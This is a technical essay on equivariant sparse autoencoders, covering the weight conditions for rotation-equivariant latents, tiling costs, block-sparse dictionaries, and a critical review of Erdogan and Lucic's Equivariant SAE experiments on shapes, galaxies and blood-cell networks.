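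The networks retain information about orientation despite the weakening. A linear probe explained more than 95% of the variance in the gratings' orientation at every layer of every model tested, including layers where few latents were selective. In those layers, orientation is still easy to read from the whole activation, but it no longer determines which gratings have similar activations.

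## What equivariance requires of a sparse dictionary

An SAE's latents are equivariant only if its weights meet exact conditions. Ordinary latents can meet these conditions for a limited set of rotations, such as quarter turns, but they can meet them for all rotations only if they do not depend on any part of the input that changes under rotation. Results from the literature are credited by name below, and the other steps follow from the definitions by direct calculation.

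### Conditions on the weights

Suppose that transforming the input changes the activation by a fixed matrix:

$$h(gx) = \rho(g)\,h(x).$$

The matrices must combine in the same way as the transformations, so the matrix for a half turn is the square of the matrix for a quarter turn. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group. The equation holds only approximately in ordinary networks, as with the linear maps that Lenc and Vedaldi fitted to AlexNet.

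Latents are equivariant if the transformation only reorders the code. Let $P(g)$ be the permutation matrix that does the reordering, so that $z(gx) = P(g)\,z(x)$. The reconstruction transforms correctly if decoding the reordered code gives the same result as transforming the original reconstruction:

$$D\,P(g)\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \rho(g)\,(D z + b_{\text{dec}}).$$

This holds for every code $z$ if

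$$D\,P(g) = \rho(g)\,D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho(g)\,b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The condition on $D$ requires that if the transformation moves latent $i$'s value to latent $j$, it also maps latent $i$'s direction to latent $j$'s direction. The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ must stay the same under every transformation.

The encoder also has to produce the reordered code when it receives the transformed activation. It does so if

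$$W_{\text{enc}}\,\rho(g) = P(g)\,W_{\text{enc}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(g)\,b_{\text{enc}} = b_{\text{enc}} .$$

The condition on $b_{\text{enc}}$ requires latents that are transformed copies of one another to share a bias. In a JumpReLU SAE, they must also share a threshold. ReLU applies the same function to every entry, so reordering the entries before or after ReLU gives the same result. The same is true of TopK, except when entries tie. If a plus sign in the centre of an image activates four rotated latents equally and $k = 1$, the encoder can keep only one of them. The plus sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so the encoder will keep the same latent again, although equivariance requires it to keep the rotated one.

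### Four latents for quarter turns

Suppose a network represents the direction a triangle points as a position in a plane, with "up" at (0, 1) and "right" at (1, 0). A clockwise quarter turn of the image changes the activation from $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$. A dictionary made of the direction (0, 1) and its three rotated copies has latents for up, right, down and left.

If the encoder uses the same four directions with no biases, the activation (1, 3) has the code (3, 1, 0, 0). After a quarter turn, the activation is (3, −1) and the code is (0, 3, 1, 0). Every value has moved one place along, as the conditions require. The SAE needs to learn only one of the four directions, because the turns generate the others.

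A feature with its own symmetry needs fewer latents, as with the line detectors in InceptionV1. A line needs two, and a plus sign needs one.

An equivariant code could in principle transform by a matrix other than a permutation. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong et al., 2024) determines which matrices are compatible with a continuous function applied to each entry separately. Only permutations are compatible with every such function. ReLU also allows the matrix to multiply entries by positive numbers, but for a finite group, rescaling the latents removes these factors.

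The theorem doesn't cover TopK or JumpReLU, but non-negative codes lead to a similar restriction. If each latent can be active alone, the matrix and its inverse must both map non-negative codes to non-negative codes. The matrix can then only reorder the latents and rescale them by positive factors.

### Why all rotations are different

With a finite number of latents, no permutation can follow every rotation of the plane. Take four latents and a rotation of 48 degrees, which is the same as 24 rotations of 2 degrees. A 2-degree rotation must reorder the latents in some way. Repeating any reordering of four items 24 times puts them back where they started, so the 48-degree rotation leaves the order unchanged. The same argument works for any angle $\theta$ and any number of latents $m$:

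$$P(\theta) = P\!\left(\frac{\theta}{m!}\right)^{m!} = I .$$

Every latent is therefore invariant. The decoder condition becomes $D = \rho(\theta) D$, so every direction in the dictionary must stay the same under every rotation. Suppose an activation is $(x, y, s)$, and rotating the image turns $(x, y)$ but leaves $s$ unchanged. An SAE with such latents can reconstruct $s$, but its output for $(x, y)$ is always $(0, 0)$, so it loses all information about orientation.

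Pacini and colleagues prove a more general version for compact connected groups, such as the group of rotations in three dimensions. A network that applies a non-linear function to each entry separately can be exactly equivariant to such a group only if it is invariant. A dictionary with 16 rotated copies of each direction avoids this problem because it is exactly equivariant to only 16 turns, and at best approximately equivariant to the angles in between.

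### Accurate reconstruction without equivariant latents

The dictionary with four directions also shows why reconstruction error can't be used to test latents for equivariance. A ReLU encoder splits $x$ and $y$ into their positive and negative parts, so the decoder reproduces every point of the plane exactly, and the reconstruction is equivariant to every rotation. But the code for (1, 0) has one active latent, and after a 45-degree rotation it has two, so reordering the latents can't turn the first code into the second.

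A direct measure compares the codes themselves:

$$\varepsilon(g) = \min_P \frac{\sum_x \lVert z(gx) - P z(x)\rVert_2^2}{\sum_x \big(\lVert z(gx)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert z(x)\rVert_2^2\big)} .$$

The minimum is over all permutations $P$. For non-negative codes, this equivariance error is 0 if one permutation accounts for the change in every code, and 1 if the codes don't overlap under any permutation. For points spread evenly around a circle, the four-direction dictionary has an equivariance error of 0 at 90 degrees and about 0.24 at 45 degrees. Its reconstruction error is 0 at both angles.

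With thousands of latents, some reordering will fit any set of images fairly well by chance, so researchers should choose $P$ using one set of images and calculate the error on another. They should also check that applying the quarter-turn reordering four times restores the original order. The error is low for invariant latents too, so it helps to report how much of the activity moves between latents. The fitted $P$ also shows which latents are rotated copies of one another.

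### The cost of covering a circle with single latents

If a feature's activation moves around a circle as the image rotates, an SAE can represent it with one active latent at a time, but only approximately. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one and $N$ latents point in evenly spaced directions. Each activation is within an angle of $\pi/N$ of the nearest direction. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the best coefficient is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average over the circle is

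$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N} \sin^2\varphi \; d\varphi \;=\; \frac12 - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N} .$$

This is also the fraction of variance unexplained, because every activation is at a distance of one from the centre.

| Latents | Average squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the average error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. With two active latents, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Language model SAEs can produce the same tiling for the days of the week.

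The cost rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that fills part of a $d$-dimensional sphere, with at most $k$ active latents, where $k$ is less than $d$. For activations of length $t$ and a largest allowed error of $\epsilon$, the number of directions must be at least

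$$C\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. With one active latent, halving $\epsilon$ doubles this minimum for a circle and multiplies it by 16 for a five-dimensional feature. If $d$ latents can be active and coefficients can be negative, $d$ directions are enough.

Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that if features occupy orthogonal directions and each latent serves only one feature, the loss is a sum of one term per feature. Each term depends on how often the feature occurs and how many latents it has.

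For example, suppose the circle in the table is present in 10% of inputs and already has 16 latents. A 17th would lower the average error per input by about 0.00014. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, this is a larger reduction than a first latent would give for an equally strong feature that occurs in fewer than one in 7,000 inputs. A frequent rotating feature could therefore crowd rare features out of the dictionary.

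### Latents with several coordinates

A block-sparse dictionary can avoid this tiling, because a block of two directions, $D_b$, covers the whole plane of the circle. The encoder decides whether the block is active from the length of its vector of coefficients, $z_b$, and rotating the image changes the vector's angle but not its length. The decoder condition becomes

$$\rho(g)\,D_b = D_b\,R_b(g),$$

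where $R_b(g)$ rotates the two coordinates within the block.

Fel and colleagues reach the same selection rule without assuming any input symmetry. Any pair of perpendicular axes describes a plane equally well, so they argue that the sparsity penalty shouldn't depend on which pair the SAE happens to use. They also leave out ReLU, because allowing only non-negative coordinates would restrict the block to part of the plane. One of their designs shortens each vector by a fixed amount $\theta$ and removes it if it is shorter than that:

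$$z_b \;\mapsto\; \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\lVert z_b\rVert_2},\; 0\right) z_b .$$

Shortening the vector (3, 4) by $\theta = 1$ gives (2.4, 3.2), and a clockwise quarter turn then gives (3.2, −2.4). Turning the original vector first gives (4, −3), which also shortens to (3.2, −2.4), so shortening and rotating can happen in either order. Fel and colleagues' other two designs keep only the $k$ longest vectors.

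According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), blocks should in theory reduce tiling, and some evidence from language models supports this. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected units that responded to month names and found 77 ordinary latents but only eight blocks. The averages for the 12 months formed a complete ring within the most important block. On GPT-2, their method also reduced absorption, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

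For a dictionary of blocks to be equivariant, each block has to span a space that every rotation maps to itself, because rotations can't permute a finite number of blocks any more than they can permute single latents. Training only on reconstruction error and sparsity doesn't enforce this, so using blocks doesn't guarantee equivariance.

### Rotation types and channel mixing

Representation theory shows which spaces meet this requirement. *A Complete Guide to Spherical Equivariant Graph Transformers* (Tang, 2025) explains that a change of basis can split a representation into small independent parts called irreducible representations. For rotations of the plane, each part is either a single number that never changes or a pair of numbers that rotates by a whole-number multiple of the image's rotation angle.

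The direction a triangle points has type 1 because it returns to its starting value after one full turn of the image, and the orientation of a line has type 2 because it returns after half a turn. For rotations in three dimensions, each part has an odd number of dimensions (1, 3, 5 and so on).

A layer can have several copies of each type, called channels. Schur's lemma implies that an equivariant linear map can mix channels of the same type but not channels of different types. In the plane, the map can also rotate a channel by a fixed angle. Suppose an activation has two channels of type 1 and two of type 2, which makes eight numbers in total. An unrestricted linear map from this space to itself has 64 adjustable weights, but an equivariant one has only 16.

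Pacini and colleagues show that, for finite groups, functions such as ReLU can act separately on the coordinates of this basis without breaking equivariance only if the group leaves every part unchanged. An equivariant dictionary therefore has to use either ReLU on latents that the group permutes, or irreducible parts with an activation function that depends on their lengths.

A real feature may also combine several types. A curve detector responds strongly over a narrow range of angles and weakly elsewhere, and describing this response takes several waves with different frequencies. Fel and colleagues found such additional waves in InceptionV1's curve manifold. If each latent has only one type, a single curve feature is spread over several latents that are always active together. A larger block can hold the whole feature, but it can also represent combinations that no curve produces.

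### Sparse coding with rotated patterns

Researchers in sparse coding faced similar problems with raw images before SAEs became popular. *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding* (McCann, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2018) used artificial patches that each contained two lines crossing at random angles. Ordinary sparse coding learned blurry, roughly circular patterns instead of a line. Rotating each patch to a standard orientation first wouldn't have solved this, because the two lines point in different directions.

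McCann and colleagues instead learned a single pattern and let the code use rotated copies of it, which recovered the line. Rotating a patch by one of the allowed angles shifts its code in a circle, as with the four triangle latents. To speed this up, they described the patches with waves around concentric rings, so that rotating a patch only multiplied each wave's coefficient by a complex number. Their method could then code 10,000 patches of 11 by 11 pixels in 45 seconds.

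Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, built rotated patterns into a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a sparse coding algorithm. Each layer had 60 filters. One version learned all of them, while the others learned 15 or 10 and generated the rest by rotation:

| Filters learned per layer | Rotation step | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Learned parameters |
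|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 85.5% | 71.9% | 56,290 |
| 15 | 90 degrees | 86.6% | 72.2% | 21,730 |
| 10 | 60 degrees | 80.1% | 73.1% | 17,890 |

Sharing filters saved many parameters with little or no loss of accuracy, except with 60-degree steps on rotated digits. Theodosis and Ba suspect the drop there came from rotating filters on a square grid, where rotated pixels line up with the grid only at multiples of 90 degrees.

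A dictionary can also contain infinitely many rotated or shifted copies, since the argument against permuting latents applies only to finite dictionaries. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) stores a few patterns and defines the dictionary as all the copies produced by applying a group's transformations to them. On 1,000 artificial signals made from shifted patterns, this method converged to the true dictionary in about 30 steps, while ordinary dictionary learning hadn't found it after 100. Using the symmetry helped most when there were few signals or when the signals didn't include every shift.

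### Separating a feature from its orientation

Another approach is to make the latents invariant and represent the transformation separately. Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Images with Lie Group Transformations and Sparse Coding*, describe an image $I$ as

$$I \approx W R(s)\,W^{\top}\Phi\,\alpha .$$

The dictionary $\Phi$ and the sparse code $\alpha$ build a shape in a standard position, and the rest of the formula transforms it by an amount $s$. The matrix $R(s)$ rotates several planes at different whole-number rates, which are the rotation types described above. Rotating the image changes $s$ but not $\alpha$. The method learned both the digits and the transformations, without labels, from handwritten digits transformed in known ways.

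This avoids the limit on invariant latents because the decoder receives $s$ as well as the code. In theory, the method applies only to continuous transformations that repeat and can be combined in any order, which excludes reflections and three-dimensional rotations. Chau and colleagues found that it could still learn some other transformations approximately. Erdogan and Lucic divide network activations in a similar way, using a learned matrix for the transformation.

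One transformation for the whole image isn't enough if two objects turn independently. In *Transformational Sparse Coding*, Gklezakos and Rao (2017) therefore gave each pattern its own transformation. Searching for the best transformations for each image tended to get stuck on small ones, so they instead learned a fixed set for each pattern. With eight patterns and eight versions of each, their model had 1,176 parameters, compared with 6,336 for ordinary sparse coding with 64 patterns, but its error was about 10% higher.

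Most of these methods work on pixels or signals, where researchers can calculate what a transformation does. For the activations of an ordinary network, they must first estimate $\rho(g)$, and any error in the estimate limits how equivariant the dictionary can be.

### Rotating the input or changing the coordinates

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines a different kind of transformation, which changes the coordinates of the activation but not the input. If $h$ becomes $Ah + t$, one can keep the code the same by replacing $D$ with $AD$ and $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}A^{-1}$, and adjusting the biases to account for $t$.

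This works for every SAE, whether or not its dictionary has any symmetry, because the weights change along with the coordinates. When the input rotates, however, the weights stay fixed, so the condition $D P(g) = \rho(g) D$ is much stronger. It requires that transforming the dictionary give back the same dictionary in a different order.

The choice of coordinates still affects how researchers measure and train a dictionary. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate by a factor of ten turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A test that matches latents by cosine similarity can therefore give different results in different coordinates. Yao and colleagues also point out that the squared reconstruction error stays the same for every error only if $A$ preserves lengths.

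This matters for symmetry if a network stretches activations as it rotates them. Suppose a quarter turn changes $(x, y)$ to $(2y, -x/2)$. Four turns still restore the original activation, but the four copies of "up" are now (0, 1), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (−2, 0). A 10% error on a triangle pointing right adds four times as much to the loss as a 10% error on one pointing up. Training can therefore favour left and right even if all four directions are equally common.

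If the SAE also keeps every decoder direction at length one, a quarter turn has to double or halve the coefficients as well as move them. Latents for different orientations then need different biases or thresholds. Changing to coordinates in which $\rho(g)$ preserves lengths would remove this imbalance, but it could make the features harder to recover, as it did in one of Xiao and Wilson's synthetic tests.

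## Experiments with equivariant sparse autoencoders

Ordinary latents can't transform to match every rotation of an image, so Erdogan and Lucic train an SAE to give the same code for every orientation. They separately learn a matrix that transforms the reconstruction to match the image's actual orientation. They call the combination an Equivariant SAE, although its latents are invariant.

They first described the idea in a November 2025 workshop paper, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, which used artificial images of shapes, 90-degree rotations and two small networks. The current version, revised in 2026, adds mirror flips, a toy model with known features, a pretrained vision transformer, and real images of galaxies and blood cells. It also fixes an unfair comparison in the workshop paper, where the Equivariant SAEs had a two-layer encoder and the ordinary SAEs had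 a linear one. O'Neill and colleagues had already found that an extra encoder layer improves an ordinary SAE, so some of the reported advantage may have come from the extra layer rather than from symmetry. In the current version, every SAE has a two-layer encoder.

### One code for every orientation

Erdogan and Lucic extend the linear representation hypothesis to a transformed input $gx$:

$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\,\psi(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\big(\rho(g)\,d_i\big).$$

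Rotating the image leaves every coefficient $z_i$ unchanged and moves every direction $d_i$ by the same matrix $\rho(g)$.

In the last section's example, the four orientations of a triangle have the activations (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and an ordinary SAE might use four latents for them. An Equivariant SAE can use one, with the direction (0, 1) and a coefficient of 1 for all four activations. Its reconstruction is always (0, 1), the upright triangle. This is the canonical member of the orbit, the one the researcher has chosen as the standard. Applying the quarter-turn matrix to the reconstruction once gives (1, 0), the triangle pointing right.

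A linear encoder can't produce this code. If its direction is $w$ and its bias is $b$, the pre-activations for the upright and inverted triangles are $w\cdot(0,1) + b$ and $-w\cdot(0,1) + b$. These are equal only if the vertical component of $w$ is zero. Likewise, the pre-activations for the left and right triangles are equal only if its horizontal component is zero. A two-layer encoder can produce the code, with four hidden units that each detect one orientation and a second layer that adds them up.

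So the four orientation detectors have moved from the dictionary into the encoder's hidden layer. Erdogan and Lucic argue that two layers are too simple to detect features that the network would need complex computation to find. But adding up four detectors is simple, so the encoder could do it even if the network never combines them. An accurate latent for "triangle in any orientation" is therefore weak evidence that the network has such a variable.

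### Three training losses

Let $h$ be the activation for the canonical image and $h_g$ the activation for a transformed copy. Write $E(h)$ for the SAE's code and $S(h)$ for its reconstruction. Erdogan and Lucic try three losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{canonical}} = \lVert h - S(h_g)\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert h - S(h)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert E(h) - E(h_g)\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{output}} = \lVert h - S(h)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert S(h) - S(h_g)\rVert_2^2$$

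With the canonical loss, the SAE reconstructs the canonical (upright) activation from a rotated one, so a single term trains both reconstruction and invariance. With the latent and output losses, the SAE reconstructs only canonical activations, and a penalty applies when a rotated copy gives a different result. The latent loss compares codes, so rotated copies update only the encoder, while the output loss compares reconstructions, so they also update the dictionary. All three use a TopK rule to keep the code sparse, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all the experiments.

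Longer decoder directions and smaller coefficients lower the latent loss, as they do the L1 penalty, without changing the reconstructions. Holding the directions at a fixed length would close this loophole, which the output loss doesn't have.

### Learning what a rotation does

In an ordinary network, nobody knows $\rho(g)$ in advance, so Erdogan and Lucic estimate it. For the group $C_4$ of quarter turns they learn one matrix, $M$. For $D_4$, which adds mirror flips and has eight members, they learn a second matrix, $R$. If $x_{p,q}$ is the image $x$ after $q$ flips and $p$ quarter turns, training minimises

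$$\mathcal L_M = \lVert \psi(x_{p,q}) - M^p R^q\,\psi(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

A half turn uses $M^2$, and a three-quarter turn uses $M^3$. Both matrices start as the identity, which would be correct for an invariant network. Training moves them away from it only as far as the activations require. The workshop paper calls the SAEs "adaptively equivariant" for this reason.

This step doesn't involve the SAE, so researchers can train the matrices before, after or alongside it, even on different images. For an activation of 256 numbers, $M$ has 65,536 weights regardless of how many latents the dictionary has. Gorton's group crosscoders, by comparison, store a separate block for every latent and every transformation. Researchers can also inspect the dictionary by applying $M$ to it. If a direction hardly changes, the network represents that feature in much the same way at every orientation.

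### The toy model

The first experiment uses artificial activations that obey the revised hypothesis exactly. Each activation has 16 dimensions and is a sum of features drawn from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32 nearly perpendicular directions. Each of the $N$ features is present with probability $1/N$, so an activation has one feature on average. A known matrix then transforms the whole activation. In the main test, applying the matrix four times restores the original activation, which gives an orbit of size 4. Further tests use orbits of size 8, 16 and 32.

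Erdogan and Lucic compare the Equivariant SAEs with five baselines: ordinary TopK SAEs and Archetypal SAEs, each in two widths, and group crosscoders. An Archetypal SAE restricts each direction to a weighted average of real activations. The narrow SAEs have as many latents as the Equivariant SAEs. The wide ones have four times as many, enough to give each feature one latent per orientation when orbits have four members. The ordinary and Archetypal SAEs also train on transformed inputs.

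The Equivariant SAEs reconstructed the inputs less accurately than the ordinary ones. But as the number of features grew, their directions matched the true features better than those of the ordinary SAEs, and their latents detected those features better. The same was true for the larger orbits. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs "cheat" by learning directions that help reconstruct many different inputs but don't match any feature.

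That is plausible for the narrow SAEs. The eight features have orbits of four, so the transformed data contain up to 32 directions, but a narrow SAE has only eight latents. This can lead to feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging also requires correlated features, and the toy data have them because the whole input turns at once. Two features both appear in a given orientation four times as often as they would if they turned independently.

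The recovery score is also somewhat biased toward the Equivariant SAEs. It pairs latents with the true features in their *canonical* orientation and averages the cosine similarities. A narrow ordinary SAE that learned some features perfectly, but rotated by 90 degrees, would get no credit for them, whereas the Equivariant SAEs learn during training which orientation is canonical. The wide SAEs are a better comparison because they have room for all the orientations, including the canonical one.

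In a robustness test, Erdogan and Lucic chose the canonical orientations at random in each of five runs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.73 and 0.88, depending on the loss and the number of features, so a typical direction was roughly 30 to 45 degrees off. The best single latent for a feature detected it with an average F1 of 0.61 to 0.68 when there were eight features, but only 0.29 to 0.45 when there were 32. They describe this as a slight drop from the main results, but the scores are modest for data that fit the method's assumptions exactly.

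### Shapes in four quadrants

The second experiment uses real networks and artificial pictures. Each image has one of eight shapes in each quadrant. Erdogan and Lucic trained a fully connected and a convolutional autoencoder on 10,000 such images, with random rotations or flips, and also used a vision transformer pretrained on photographs. They then asked 180 yes-or-no questions of four types:

- 8 about whether a shape is present at all
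- 28 about whether it is present in a particular orientation
- 32 about whether it is in a particular quadrant
- 112 about whether it is in a particular quadrant *and* orientation

Only the answers to the first type stay the same when the image turns.

The classifiers were boosted decision trees, trained on the SAE's latents and on its reconstructions. For the Equivariant SAEs, these were the reconstructions transformed by $M$ and $R$. Each classifier used only the few coordinates that differed most between positive and negative examples. The table below gives F1 scores for reconstructions, with eight active latents and 16 coordinates, averaged over the three networks. The Equivariant SAEs in it use the canonical loss.

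| Question | Narrow, $C_4$ | Wide, $C_4$ | Equivariant, $C_4$ | Narrow, $D_4$ | Wide, $D_4$ | Equivariant, $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.891 | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.824 |
| Shape and quadrant | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.736 | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.597 |

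One of the three Equivariant SAEs had the best score in 79 of 80 comparisons across all settings. The exception, shown in the table, was locating shapes in flipped images, where the wide ordinary SAE did better. The other two losses didn't change that result. On the simplest question with flips, the Equivariant SAE's lead of 0.008 is smaller than the standard error. The wide Archetypal SAE usually scored lowest, and it scored 0.457 on that question.

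The Equivariant SAE's advantage was largest when classifiers used few coordinates. With four active latents, rotations only and a single coordinate, its score for shape and orientation was 0.450, compared with 0.106 for the narrow ordinary SAE. With 16 coordinates, the scores were 0.798 and 0.647.

A shape with no symmetry of its own has four versions under rotations alone, but eight under $D_4$, which also includes flips. The wide SAE has four times the width, so it has only half the latents it would need to give each of the eight versions its own.

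The toy model's trade-off between probing and reconstruction is not a general rule. In the two autoencoders trained on shapes, the Equivariant SAEs gave better probes without worse reconstruction. Where the trade-off does occur, it comes partly from the task, since recovering an upright activation from a rotated one is harder than copying the input, and any error in $M$ adds to the total error. Erdogan and Lucic are right that choosing by reconstruction error alone would have meant choosing the less useful SAE in such cases. But they compared SAEs trained for different goals, so the result doesn't suggest that a researcher should prefer the less accurate of two otherwise similar SAEs.

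### Galaxies and blood cells

For real images, Erdogan and Lucic used two networks that other groups had trained. One is a convolutional network trained on a million galaxy images and fine-tuned on another 170,000. The other, DinoBloom, is a vision transformer trained on more than 380,000 images of single blood cells. They took one summary activation from DinoBloom for each cell image. For the galaxies, they used the output of the network's middle layer and treated the 256 channels at each position in the image as a separate activation.

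The labels were four types of galaxy and 18 types of cell, all equally common in the data. Rotating or flipping an image does not change its label. Logistic regression predicted the label from the latents alone, with 8, 16 or 32 of them active.

The Equivariant SAEs again led to better classifiers than the baselines, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The best of the three losses for galaxies was not the best for cells, and Erdogan and Lucic have no rule for choosing in advance. Someone with labelled images can try all three and compare the classifiers, but this test isn't available when the goal is to discover unknown features.

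The classifiers did not use reconstructions, so $M$ and $R$ played no part in these results. The galaxy and cell experiments therefore test the invariant SAE, but not whether the whole system turns features correctly.

Erdogan and Lucic use probing to compare these SAEs with one another and don't recommend any of them as classifiers. They note that a probe on the original activations often does better, as in the larger comparisons on language models.

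### How much the matrix explains

The rest of the method assumes that one matrix, $M$, can describe what a rotation does to every activation. Erdogan and Lucic support this assumption with the fraction of variance in the transformed activations that $M$ predicts, which was over 97% for all three networks tested on shapes. This result isn't conclusive, because the fraction would also be high for a network that hardly responds to rotation, even if $M$ left the activations unchanged.

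They therefore compare $M$ with the identity, which leaves the activation as it was. The more informative number is how much of the *remaining* variance the learned matrix explains:

$$\frac{R^2_M - R^2_I}{1 - R^2_I} .$$

For the vision transformer, the identity already explains about 95% of the variance, and $M$ raises this to about 98%. That is 3 of the remaining 5 percentage points. Before rounding, the share is 62%. These are the shares for 90-degree rotations:

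| Network | Share of the remaining variance that $M$ explains |
|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | at least 90% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 62% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 48% |
| Galaxy network | 37% |

The convolutional autoencoder gives the strongest support for the assumption. Its activations change a great deal when the image is rotated, since the identity explains only 18% of the variance, and a single matrix predicts almost all of the change. But it is a small network trained on artificial images, and the assumption holds less well for the large pretrained networks. In DinoBloom, $M$ raises the explained variance from 78% to about 89%, so even if the SAE reconstructed every canonical activation perfectly, applying $M$ to the reconstructions would leave about 11% of the variance unexplained.

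The low share for galaxies may be partly due to the choice of activation. A rotation changes the channel values and moves each part of the galaxy to a different position. A matrix that mixes 256 channels can model only the change in channel values, so the result depends on which positions one compares. Lenc and Vedaldi's maps for AlexNet modeled both changes.

None of the five networks is strictly equivariant to the rotations tested. The convolutional ones are designed to handle shifts but not rotations, and the two autoencoders were trained on rotated images, which encourages equivariance but doesn't guarantee it. In a strictly equivariant network, the architecture determines $\rho(g)$, so a researcher could use the exact matrix instead of estimating it. Erdogan and Lucic mention this option but don't test it, so their experiments can't separate errors caused by the SAE's design from errors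 caused by the network's inexact equivariance.

### Labels that reward invariance

When a label doesn't depend on orientation, it is easier to predict from inputs that don't either, even if those inputs have nothing to do with meaningful features. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) showed this with handwritten digits in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*. They passed the activations of a rotation-equivariant network through random linear maps, constrained only to give the same result for every rotation. A simple classifier that looks up the most similar examples recognised digits better from these random projections than from the original activations.

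A random projection has learned nothing about digits, but it helps because it puts a rotated 7 next to an upright 7. The better scores for galaxies and cells could have the same cause. If so, they would show that the latents are invariant, which the training loss already requires, but would be weak evidence that the latents correspond to better features. Hansen and colleagues saw a similar effect of orientation in an ordinary convolutional network trained on rotated digits, so the problem isn't limited to specially designed networks.

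A simple control, averaging an ordinary SAE's codes over all four rotations of an image, would separate the two explanations. A triangle whose rotations have the codes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on would then get (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) whichever way it originally pointed. Averaging makes any SAE's codes invariant to quarter turns without retraining, but it requires running the network four times. None of the five baselines does this. If the averaged codes classified galaxies as well as the Equivariant SAE's latents did, the remaining case for the new design would be its smaller dictionary and the readability of its latents. Nobody has yet tested that readability by asking people or language models to describe the latents.

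Invariance can also discard information that someone needs. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the familiar case of networks that lose colour as a feature when trained to ignore changes of colour. The Equivariant SAE's latents lose information about orientation. In the workshop paper, probes on these latents did worse on questions about orientation and position, as expected, while probes on the turned reconstructions did well.

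### Supplying the rotation

Calculating those turned reconstructions, $M^p R^q S(h_g)$, requires knowing $p$ and $q$, the number of turns and flips that produced the image. The researchers knew both in the experiments because they rotated the images themselves. The ordinary SAEs do not receive this information.

This could explain much of the advantage on questions about orientation. If all the shapes in a canonical image are upright and the image turns clockwise by 90 degrees, every triangle in it points right. To answer "Is there a triangle pointing right?", it's then enough to know that there is a triangle and that $p = 1$. The Equivariant SAE has to find only the triangle, since $M^p$ adds the orientation afterwards, while an ordinary SAE has to find both the triangle and its orientation and fit them into eight active latents.

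The scores fit this explanation. With flips, the Equivariant SAE led the wide ordinary one by 0.271 on shape and orientation, but by only 0.008 on shape alone. Erdogan and Lucic take the same pattern to mean that modelling symmetry helps more when the question depends on it. Both explanations may be partly right. Giving the ordinary SAE's classifier the values of $p$ and $q$ as two extra inputs would show how much of the gap remains.

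The encoder needs only the activation, so it can compute latents for a new image whose rotation is unknown. One could then estimate the rotation by applying each possible rotation to the canonical reconstruction and choosing the result closest to the real activation. For example, if the activation is (1, 0) and the canonical reconstruction is (0, 1), a single quarter turn makes them match exactly. This method is less reliable for more invariant networks because the candidates differ less. In the vision transformer, the four candidates would be almost identical.

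Other methods train the model to output the orientation too. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* splits each code into an invariant part and a pose, which is a member of the group, so rotating the input changes only the pose. Training still requires knowing how pairs of inputs are related. The software library equiadapt trains a network to choose a standard orientation for each input, passes the rotated input to an ordinary pretrained model, and can reverse the rotation at the end. An Equivariant SAE with either addition could output "triangle, pointing right" by itself.

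### Which way up is a galaxy?

Triangles, faces and handwritten digits have a natural upright position. Hansen and colleagues point out that most image classification problems, such as classifying galaxies or blood cells, have no such alignment. A researcher can still choose one orientation of each image as canonical, such as the one in the original file, but the choice is arbitrary.

The arbitrary choice of orientation for stored images can make the training task impossible to do well. Suppose half of the triangle images in a collection are stored pointing up and half pointing right, and the SAE is trained on all four rotations of every image. An upright triangle, with the activation (0, 1), may then be an unrotated image from the first half or a rotated one from the second. Under the canonical loss, the target is (0, 1) in the first case and (1, 0) in the second. Because the input is the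 same in both cases, the SAE's best output is the average, (0.5, 0.5). Its squared error is 0.5, half of the activation's squared length. Applying $M$ transforms this output but can't correct it.

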